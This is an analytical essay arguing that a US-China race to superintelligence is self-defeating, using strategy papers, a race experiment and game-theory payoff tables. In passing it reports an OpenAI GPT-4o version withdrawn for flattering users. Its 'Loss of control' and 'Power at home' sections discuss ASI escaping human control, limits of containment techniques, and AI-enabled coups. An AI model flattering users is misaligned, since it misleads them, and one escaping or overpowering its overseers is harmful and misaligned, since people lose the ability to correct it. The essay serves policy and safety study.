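# The argument that racing to dominate in AI is self-defeating

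## The case for racing, and how talk of a race can start one

Critics who call racing to dominate in AI self-defeating argue that a country makes itself less safe by hurrying to build superhuman AI before its rivals, even if it comes first. They mainly address the United States, where many officials and technology executives believe the country has to build such AI before China does.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) imagine a gap between ASI and people as wide as the one between people and frogs or fieldmice. Loss of control means that people can no longer constrain what an AI system does. A decisive advantage is a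 lead large enough to overpower all rivals, including their nuclear deterrents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, described the result as "complete world domination".

Racing, in a stricter sense than the everyday one, means developing AI with the overriding aim of reaching AGI or ASI before a rival, and sacrificing some safety to do so. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) derive two priorities from this definition: a racing state avoids anything that would slow its own developers, including voluntary restraint, and it tries to slow everybody else's. They also point out that a race needs a finishing line, which a decisive advantage would provide in AI. There is no "GDP race", because no level of output ends the contest. A government can therefore spend heavily on AI, and badly want to lead in it, without racing in this sense.

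### The argument for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series that US policymakers reportedly read. He expected superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race for it.

His more interesting argument concerns safety. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research, which yields better systems, which speed it up further. Partway through, developers would need time for alignment, the work of making sure that the systems do what their makers intend. Only a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it to get that time. Washington could then also use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. So a person who fears dangerous AI has a reason to want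 the more careful side well in front. The weak point is the assumption that Washington would be careful. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed it would treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether ASI would be properly aligned.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a more diplomatic "entente" strategy in October 2024. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark quotes it at length to attack it in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). Under the plan, a coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, perhaps only a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, "scaling quickly" and keeping chips from its adversaries. It would pressure other countries with its military superiority and offer a share in the benefits of AI to every country that backed it. The model for this offer was Atoms for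 Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the holdouts would grow isolated until they preferred the bargain to competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the upper hand permanently.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps adds an argument about international stability in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). She thinks the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states can easily misjudge one another, and that faster development would shorten that period.

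American institutions adopted the language of a race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The White House put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The tone had not softened by late summer 2026. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and an August statement by Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressing "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Zuckerberg's phrase contains both priorities in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition.

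Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject the case, reduce it to four premises:

1. AGI is technically feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive advantage. AGI would automate most labour and speed up technology, and the economic lead would turn into a military one.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage. The usual fear is of an authoritarian state that makes its rule worldwide and permanent.
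4. Some other actor is racing too, or probably will.

Another argument for racing is that well-behaved AGI could cure diseases and raise growth, so it is better to have it sooner. Alignment researchers may also need the most capable models to study and work with, in which case slowing AI would slow safety research. If all of this is right, the two powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

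Arguments against racing began before any of these texts. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race carried its own risks. Paul Scharre, of the Washington think tank CNAS, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019 that the perception of a race would prompt everyone to rush out unsafe systems. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published "A Narrow Path", a plan for international limits on superintelligence, and that October Tegmark called the entente strategy a "suicide race". Within months, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in "The Manhattan Trap" that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that racing fails even by the standard of national self-interest. In June 2026 Harding, Turobov and colleagues questioned the race metaphor itself in *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, a Cambridge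 anthology. That October, Rendall and colleagues combined the dangers of defeat, war and loss of control in a single argument.

### How talk becomes a race

A rival's beliefs, including those about the other side, heavily influence whether it races, although nobody's opinion of the race affects whether AGI is near or what it would do for its owner. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote about this problem early, in November 2017, a few months after China's State Council had announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin had said that whoever leads in AI will rule the world.

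They distinguished the narrative of a race from an actual competitive race to develop AI, and saw risks in both. These included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with industry groups competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states declaring national ambitions.

In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Thilo Hagendorff took up the distinction between a race and the narrative of one, and argued that the narrative alone could do harm. Once people think of AI as a contest, ethical considerations start to look like "impediments", and developers drop them. He thought precaution and dialogue between research groups would suffer whether the race was "a mere narrative or a harsh reality".

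In the slides *AGI: Racing and cooperating*, Ó hÉigeartaigh explains how the narrative can lead to a race. He lists many contests already under way, over research talent, business uses, emerging markets and military applications. They have different and changing leaders, and such competition can drive innovation. He suggests that an AGI race might work differently if AGI seems imminent and people doubt that there is room for many winners. One slide reads "Beliefs matter". The combined argument is that a race starts when leaders in one country say that the first to AGI will dominate everyone else, and that they intend to be first. This claim weakens the case for safety rules at home. It also means that a foreign government that had thought of AI as one industry among several now has to consider that a rival is seeking the means to overpower it, and the prudent response is to start its own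 programme. The first country then cites that programme as proof that it was right.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore saw a role for the research community in responding to these risks, and looked for ways to foster collaboration by describing the rush to powerful AI differently. In the slides, Ó hÉigeartaigh envisioned AGI as a globally cooperative venture, safe and under control, with people around the world convinced that they will share in the benefits. He proposed work on models for a joint development project and for a global agreement on those benefits.

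There is plenty of evidence for the domestic half of the mechanism. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026) traces the use of China as an argument in American lobbying. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting areas such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website with funding from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including the one for looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".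 The paper calls the resulting trade a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the public accepts supposedly temporary risks to privacy and security in exchange for a lasting lead.

According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

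The warning could still be true even if companies profit from it, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the people raising it are true believers with legitimate concerns. Whether it is true depends on what China is actually doing.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found that neither China's public rhetoric nor the visible evidence on its investment and concentration of resources supported the view that it was pursuing an AGI race. He made the case for general readers in *The Wire China* the same year, with Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought current methods probably could not achieve it. The leadership had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a Manhattan Project for it. The government wanted AI in factories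 and offices, to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. The race to AGI that did exist, they wrote, was between American companies.

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that China is still not racing to build AGI. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 goes further, but says only that the country will "explore development paths" towards general AI. The government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would need. Zhipu AI, one of the Chinese developers that openly aim at AGI, had raised only around $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

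The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba also say they want AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) treats two races as fact, one between the superpowers and one among a handful of companies, and calls both barely controlled.

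Two cautions apply to the reassuring view that China is not racing. First, Ó hÉigeartaigh contributed to much of the case for it, including research that the Transformer article draws on, although specialists at Carnegie, Brookings and Stanford say similar things in that article. Second, low spending may not show that China lacks the motive to race. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, explains that Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so a bet on sheer computing scale would make little sense for them. If so, low spending partly reflects what China can afford, and a supporter of American export controls could take it as a sign that the controls work. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing "at any rate in public", which seems about as far as the evidence goes.

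By the same strict standard, it is not clear that the US government is racing either. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". The government has also let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which it would be unlikely to do if it were seeking a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems and that researchers still moved between countries, neither of which they would expect in a real race.

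### Whether a real rivalry can be talked away

The obvious objection is that the two countries are rivals whatever anyone calls their relationship. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that states are investing heavily in AI because it can greatly amplify their power. Changing the vocabulary would not remove that incentive. Most of the critics accept that the countries are rivals. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition inevitable for now, as does Verity Harding, who led the Cambridge anthology.

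Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that rivalry is different from racing, and that one state's racing changes what the other believes it must do. A state that races may convince its opponent that it must race too or be dominated. Racing also makes the opponent more likely to conclude, falsely, that mutual restraint was never possible. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because they think no real government is ever in that position. Neither side was yet racing when they wrote, so they saw a risk that the advice to race would become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

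The logic is sound, but there is little direct evidence that words alone have this effect. The best example is an anecdote from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for those in China who argue for safety guardrails. The evidence that actions cause escalation is stronger. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation reinforce each other, with Beijing looking for leverage that might extend to the Taiwan Strait, though this is not yet a sprint for AGI. The critics' remedy is also incomplete, because if American companies are racing one another to AGI, Beijing has reason to worry even when Washington chooses its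 words well.

The rhetoric has not closed off diplomacy entirely. In the spring of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Transformer notes that within days the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two governments were weighing official talks on AI, with Bessent in the lead.

The Cambridge anthology makes the broadest current version of the argument. According to the Bennett School of Public Policy, which published it, the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Sir Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, shows how domestic pressure can push states into competition as much as real geopolitical need does. Harding would prefer the Space Race as a model, because diplomacy eventually turned that rivalry into a framework of rules. Otherwise,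 she says in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, each country keeps up its speed and refuses to help the others go faster, because nobody can tell where the race ends.

Harding goes further and says that there is no point at which a nation has won the race. Tegmark thinks there is such a point, but that reaching it would be a catastrophe for both sides, because AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. Harding's argument will not persuade readers who already believe that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. To persuade them, the critics have to show what would happen to the country that got there first.

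## How racing raises the risks of war, lost control and concentrated power

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) try to show this by starting from the racers' own beliefs. They assume, without arguing for it, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The case for racing needs both assumptions, because the advantage has to exist and governments have to want it. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a racing country in such a world would have to finish its project without provoking a war, then keep control of the system it had built, and then stop whoever ran that system from taking over the country.

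For the first assumption to hold, ASI would have to bring a sudden leap in military power, because advantage is relative. If the improvement were gradual, rivals could build their own systems and stay roughly level, or intervene once they saw where the project was heading.

### Preventive war

Nuclear weapons protect even the weaker side in a conflict. Katzke and Futerman write that the United States might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city to do so. An American ASI that could disable China's nuclear forces would remove that protection. Beijing would therefore have a strong reason to launch a preventive cyber or military attack on data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, because afterwards it would have nothing left to deter the United States with.

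Katzke and Futerman argue that attacking a nuclear power need not be suicidal, because the attacker could limit itself to hacking, conventional missiles or, at the extreme, a small nuclear weapon. It would be betting that the United States, which also wants to avoid a nuclear war, would not start one over data centres. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to ASI in which the countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up fighting, though a war game is weak evidence of how real governments would behave.

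Espionage creates a dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its research and trained models, they can erase its lead at little cost. If they cannot, they have more reason to attack. Security measures such as cutting the project off from outside networks and keeping staff under surveillance may also drive away talented researchers, and gathering everything in one place to protect it gives an attacker a single target.

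Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which a country might race without much risk of war, and reject them all:

- The rival might not realise what ASI would mean. But then it would not be racing, and there would be no reason to hurry.
- The leader might hide how far it had got. But electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would probably give it away, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union.
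- The rival might hold back because it expected to win. But that would take a very close race, with nearly all AI resources going into ASI, and would leave none of the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wanted to "cash in".

The first of these rejections is the least convincing. A government might race in order to finish before its rival recognized the importance of AGI, and the evidence that China is not pursuing AGI suggests that it may not have recognized this yet. However, announcing a race would likely alert it.

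Secrecy also weakens Kreps's argument, in the Perry World House collection, that a faster race would be more stable. She assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published test results and the scale of computing, but a country that fears theft or attack has good reason to hide both.

The leader could instead try to reassure its rivals. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince other governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. They see two main obstacles. Penalties that look large today might look trivial to a country that had gained overwhelming power. Intentions also change, because new leaders take office and existing leaders may want more once domination is possible.

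An aggressive state could therefore fake most signals of restraint. It would pay a large sum up front to look peaceful, since it has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable. It could also make public promises and break them once nobody could punish it. Patell and Guest find more promise in costs that a state recovers only by behaving well. The United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it broke its word. But it might be willing to lose the chips in exchange for world domination, or it might take them back by force. Another option is to build AI systems that refuse to help subjugate other countries, but nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and proving their reliability to a suspicious foreign government would be very hard.

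Patell and Guest conclude that reassurance is difficult if everyone is certain the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and more feasible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible or that Washington would abuse it. With those doubts, reassurance only has to keep rivals' fear below the point at which they would attack. This seems right, but it means reassurance works worst in exactly the situation that advocates of racing describe. It also requires them to give up part of what they want, because a government cannot easily use its military superiority to pressure other countries, as Amodei's entente strategy requires, while convincing them that they have nothing to fear.

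Patell and Guest note that researchers' estimates of the likelihood of a preventive war over AI vary dramatically.

### Loss of control

If the project survives, its builders could still lose control of an ASI. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is, but argue that a decisive advantage would make it both more likely and worse. It would be worse because a system that can overwhelm a superpower's armed forces can also overwhelm those of the country that built it.

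Speed would make loss of control more likely. To be decisive, an ASI would have to outclass other countries' advanced AI as well as their armies. Gradual progress would give rivals time to catch up or intervene, so the winner would have to pull away very fast, perhaps because AI systems had started to automate AI research. Methods of control that worked on weaker systems might then fail, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. A race makes this harder still because it tempts each side to move resources from control research to capabilities research.

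Katzke and Futerman conclude that the probability of losing control "is high", but they show only that it is higher than it would be if progress were slow. If ASI turned out to be easy to control, the risk could be small even after a large increase.

Tegmark goes further in *The Hopium Wars*, arguing that the race to AGI is a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. His reason is that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. Building thinking machines has proved easier than understanding the brain, just as building flying machines proved easier than building mechanical birds. Most alignment work, he wrote in 2024, trained language models not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI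 to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids was extremely primitive. He considered it "highly unlikely" that a solution would arrive in time.

He also argues that any company claiming to have a secret plan for controlling AGI is lying. A company with a plan that worked would have every reason to share it, because if it lost the race, it would be better off with the winner's AGI under control.

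Tegmark's version works only if loss of control is very likely. If the chance were one in ten, the winner would keep control nine times out of ten and, on the racers' assumptions, would dominate the loser. The race would be terribly risky, but it could be won. Katzke and Futerman's version works even at one in ten, because they add this risk to the danger of war beforehand and dictatorship afterwards. A reader who thinks Tegmark overestimates the chance of losing control can therefore accept their argument, although it supports only the weaker conclusion that racing is a bad bet.

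Supporters of racing often hope that safety research will keep up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that much of this research is useful only to a developer who can stop. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which compares how capable a developer's AI is with how capable an AI the developer can handle safely. Tests can show that the AI is about to exceed that safe level, but the warning is of little use if the developer carries on. Techniques for containing an AI that may be misaligned work only up to a certain level of capability, so they also require the developer to stop there. Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead to work on alignment thus depends on the ability to stop, which racing weakens.

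They also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. Alignment researchers may need to study the most capable models, but if racing doubles the speed of development, they can work with each generation for only half as long before the next one replaces it. A short period might be enough if AI systems did most of the safety research, but competition would tempt developers to use that labour to make their systems more capable instead.

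### Cutting corners

All of this assumes that competitors sacrifice safety for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formalised the idea in "Racing to the precipice" (2016). In their model, coming first is valuable enough that developers gain from taking risks that make a disaster more likely.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, described signs of this in real companies in his September 2025 essay for Perry World House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other companies did. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better procedures explain some of the change but doubts they explain all of it, because companies kept releasing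 models with faults they knew about or could easily have found. For example, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company competing against one rival. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

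Whoever had got further won 100 units, worth £2, and the players split the prize if they tied. But a player who won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the player's share of unsafe moves, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Two players who always chose safe development could each expect 59 units, made up of half the prize plus one unit for each of the nine rounds in an average game. Two who always chose unsafe development could each expect 68 units multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. They would therefore do worse than the safe pair once the maximum risk passed about 13%. At a maximum risk of 60%, each could expect only about 27 units.

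Players are tempted to take risks because even a small lead wins. Against an opponent who always plays safe, a player who makes a single unsafe move gets half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at little risk.

After the first round, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their advance predictions that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that those with a greater appetite for risk in a separate gambling task would behave differently in the race.

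The researchers then searched the data for other patterns. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when their opponent had just done so. In one analysis this more than doubled the odds, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of analysis they had planned beforehand. The evidence is weaker for the finding in the title. Being behind made unsafe choices more likely when both players had just played safe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another.

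Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of the recklessness came from competition. An accident also harmed only the winner, whereas an AGI that escaped human control would harm the loser too. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, paid for part of the research. The results are modest evidence that people answer recklessness with recklessness even when both sides would do better by being careful.

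### Power at home

The third danger, concentrated power, arises even if the project succeeds and its builders keep control. Advocates of racing usually want to protect liberal democracy from an authoritarian superpower. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever directs a system capable of defeating every foreign army would have the same advantage over everybody at home. Whether this was a company, the head of the project or part of the national security establishment, they might find a coup far easier than anyone would today. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, says constitutional limits would become "merely advisory". Congress could not meaningfully oversee an agency with such a system, and the courts could not enforce a ruling against it.

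One remedy would be to build an ASI that refuses unlawful orders, as a good soldier should. But which principles should override its operators' instructions is a political and ethical question as well as a technical one, and answering it takes time and public debate. A race would allow little of either, because the project would have to move quickly and in secret.

Better technical control does not solve this problem and could make it worse, since a perfectly obedient ASI would be an ideal tool for a coup. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that people could become more likely to misuse AI if they learn that it is unlikely to take over by itself.

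American presidents have commanded enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country and have not become dictators, but this offers little reassurance about ASI. Nuclear weapons are of little use against a court or a legislature, and they need people to operate them, whereas an ASI could act by itself. A stronger objection is that democracy would have some chance of surviving an American victory, and perhaps none of surviving a Chinese one. Katzke and Futerman do not refute this, but they do show that a country racing to protect its democracy could lose it even after winning.

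### If there is no decisive advantage

Many specialists doubt that AI would give anyone a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assume it would for much of their paper, but later give several reasons for doubt. The leader would need to be far ahead. An AI at level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Such a lead is hard to keep because rivals can train their own models on the outputs of the leader's models, or steal the models themselves. Observers generally put AI companies at two or three on a scale of five security levels, where the fifth would stop a determined major state. Rivals who still could not keep up might turn to sabotage.

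The political scientist James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that even vastly superior AI would probably not cancel nuclear deterrence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once, in an operation with thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test beforehand. A near-perfect missile defence would encourage rivals to deliver their bombs in other ways, such as smuggling them into the country. North Korea has deterred an invasion by the United States despite its tiny economy.

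The best counterargument is that an intelligence explosion could put one state far ahead before anyone else could react. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that progress that fast would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that has lost control of its AI has no advantage to use.

If the doubters are right that ASI would not be decisive, the main reason to race largely disappears. The losers could catch up later or band together against the winner, so losing would not mean permanent submission. Some of the dangers shrink as well. China has less reason to attack a project that cannot cancel its nuclear deterrent, and an uncontrolled system that cannot defeat armies would be easier to contain. A supporter of racing therefore cannot use this doubt to answer Katzke and Futerman, because it also removes the motive for the race.

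Other dangers would remain. In the same collection, Karl Mueller of the think tank RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe, so fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were impossible. Companies would still have commercial reasons to cut corners. Fearon's argument is also reassuring only for countries with nuclear weapons. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties have no such deterrent, so an AI too weak to subdue China might still be strong enough to help someone seize power at home.

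## When holding back serves a state's own interest

These dangers do not settle what a single government should do. Two countries can both understand that a race may ruin them and still race, because each fears being the only one to hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as objecting that an American moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China".

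The critics answer with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The objection is correct only for some rankings of the possible outcomes, so the dispute is about which ranking a government should have.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the numbers below to represent the view of people who favour racing. Each number is one state's payoff, and the same table applies to its rival.

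| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Racing gives a state a payoff of 4 rather than 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if its rival races. Racing is better in both cases, so both states race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back. A promise of restraint would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it.

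Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to ASI is really a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt or assurance game:

| Trust dilemma | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Here a state's best choice depends on what its rival does. Joint restraint is stable because neither side gains by abandoning it, but joint racing is stable too, so two governments could end up racing simply because each expected the other to.

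The payoff table in Katzke and Futerman's paper fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. Game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. On that reading, a state that held back alone would get 2 and restraint would always be best, which contradicts the paper's text.

Suppose a state believes that its rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is the better choice if p is above 1/9, so the state needs to be only about 11% confident that its rival will do the same. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on compliance could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

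But this low threshold depends heavily on valuing racing alone at 2. If it is worth w instead, restraint pays only when p is above 1/(11 − w). When w is 9, the state needs to be 50% confident that its rival will hold back. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which restraint doesn't pay however much the state trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman have reasons to set w low, since a country racing alone could still provoke an attack, lose control of its ASI or lose its democracy. A supporter of Amodei's entente strategy would set w above 10, because they would expect a lone American project to have time to be careful and then to win everything.

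Katzke and Futerman also describe a selfish state that races despite knowing the risk. In their example, the United States is about to develop ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI instead, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control. It therefore builds ASI, though this risks human extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, said it was better to accept Nazi slavery than to take such a chance.

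If the United States came to believe that the chance of a Chinese ASI was below 10%, it would hold back for selfish reasons, so their case for cooperation does not require governments to think like Compton. The example also leaves out war and dictatorship. If those raised the total risk of building ASI above 20%, restraint would be better even without more trust in China.

Katzke and Futerman go too far, however, when they suggest that two states could establish trust merely by showing each other that they are rational. Joint racing is also a rational outcome of a trust dilemma, so each side also has to know that the other expects restraint.

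### Changing the payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma and change it in three steps. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
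| Add the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The dangers of racing reduce the value of a joint race from 2 to 1, but this does not change either state's best choice, because holding back while the rival races is worth 0. Their doubts about a decisive advantage then reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing no longer dominates, which is true only in the narrow sense that a state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. It still does better by racing if its rival races, so it should race unless it is completely certain that the rival will hold back.

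In the last step, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could develop safety techniques together, prevent misuse and reduce the risk of war. With these numbers, a state does better by holding back if its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. The result depends on cooperation being valuable and achievable. If a sceptic rejects that step, racing is never worse than holding back in the remaining game.

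The argument could have relied less on cooperation. Its payoffs include the dangers of racing only when both sides race, but a country that races alone can also lose control of its AGI. If that risk reduced the value of racing alone to 2, restraint would serve a state's interest at 50% confidence, even without the benefits of cooperation. The argument also sets aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival.

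### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues put that possibility at the centre of their model, published in May 2026. Dung is one of the seven authors, and two others have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025. In the model, two states each decide whether to race or pause, and the result depends on these variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
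- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, so the winner takes everything when W is 1.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is the harm to both states if the winner loses control, measured against the value of 1 for a safe win.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how far luck can outweigh capability. When it is near 0, the stronger side almost always wins.
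- The risk of catastrophe, r, is 15% if the winner was racing and zero if it was pausing. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% for equal rivals. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = r/σ. When uncertainty is 0.1, racing while an equal rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

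Two thresholds follow for equal rivals. A state should pause if its rival pauses when

C > W(1 − e^(−B))/(2r) − 1

and it should pause even if its rival races when

C > W(1 − r)(e^B − 1)/(2r) − 1.

Roussel and colleagues draw these thresholds as curves. With W at 1 and uncertainty at 0.1, their formulas give values of about 1.6 and 8.9, and the following payoffs:

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
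|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | −0.06 | Depends on trust |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.43 | Depends on trust |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause |

When C is below 1.6, the states are in what Roussel and colleagues call the Preemption world, where racing is always better. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, and above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. By the same formulas, a state in Trust needs to be about 79% confident in its rival when C is 2, but only about 20% confident when C is 5.

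In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States considers domination and loss of control equally bad. In this model that means C is 0, and racing is clearly the better choice at a 15% risk. Restraint is the better choice here only if a government regards losing control of ASI as considerably worse than losing to its rival.

Restraint becomes easier if speed is less decisive. At an uncertainty of 0.2, a state that races against an equal rival that pauses has only a 68% chance of winning, and the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. The thresholds also fall if the loser keeps something, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when W is 0.7 and uncertainty is 0.1.

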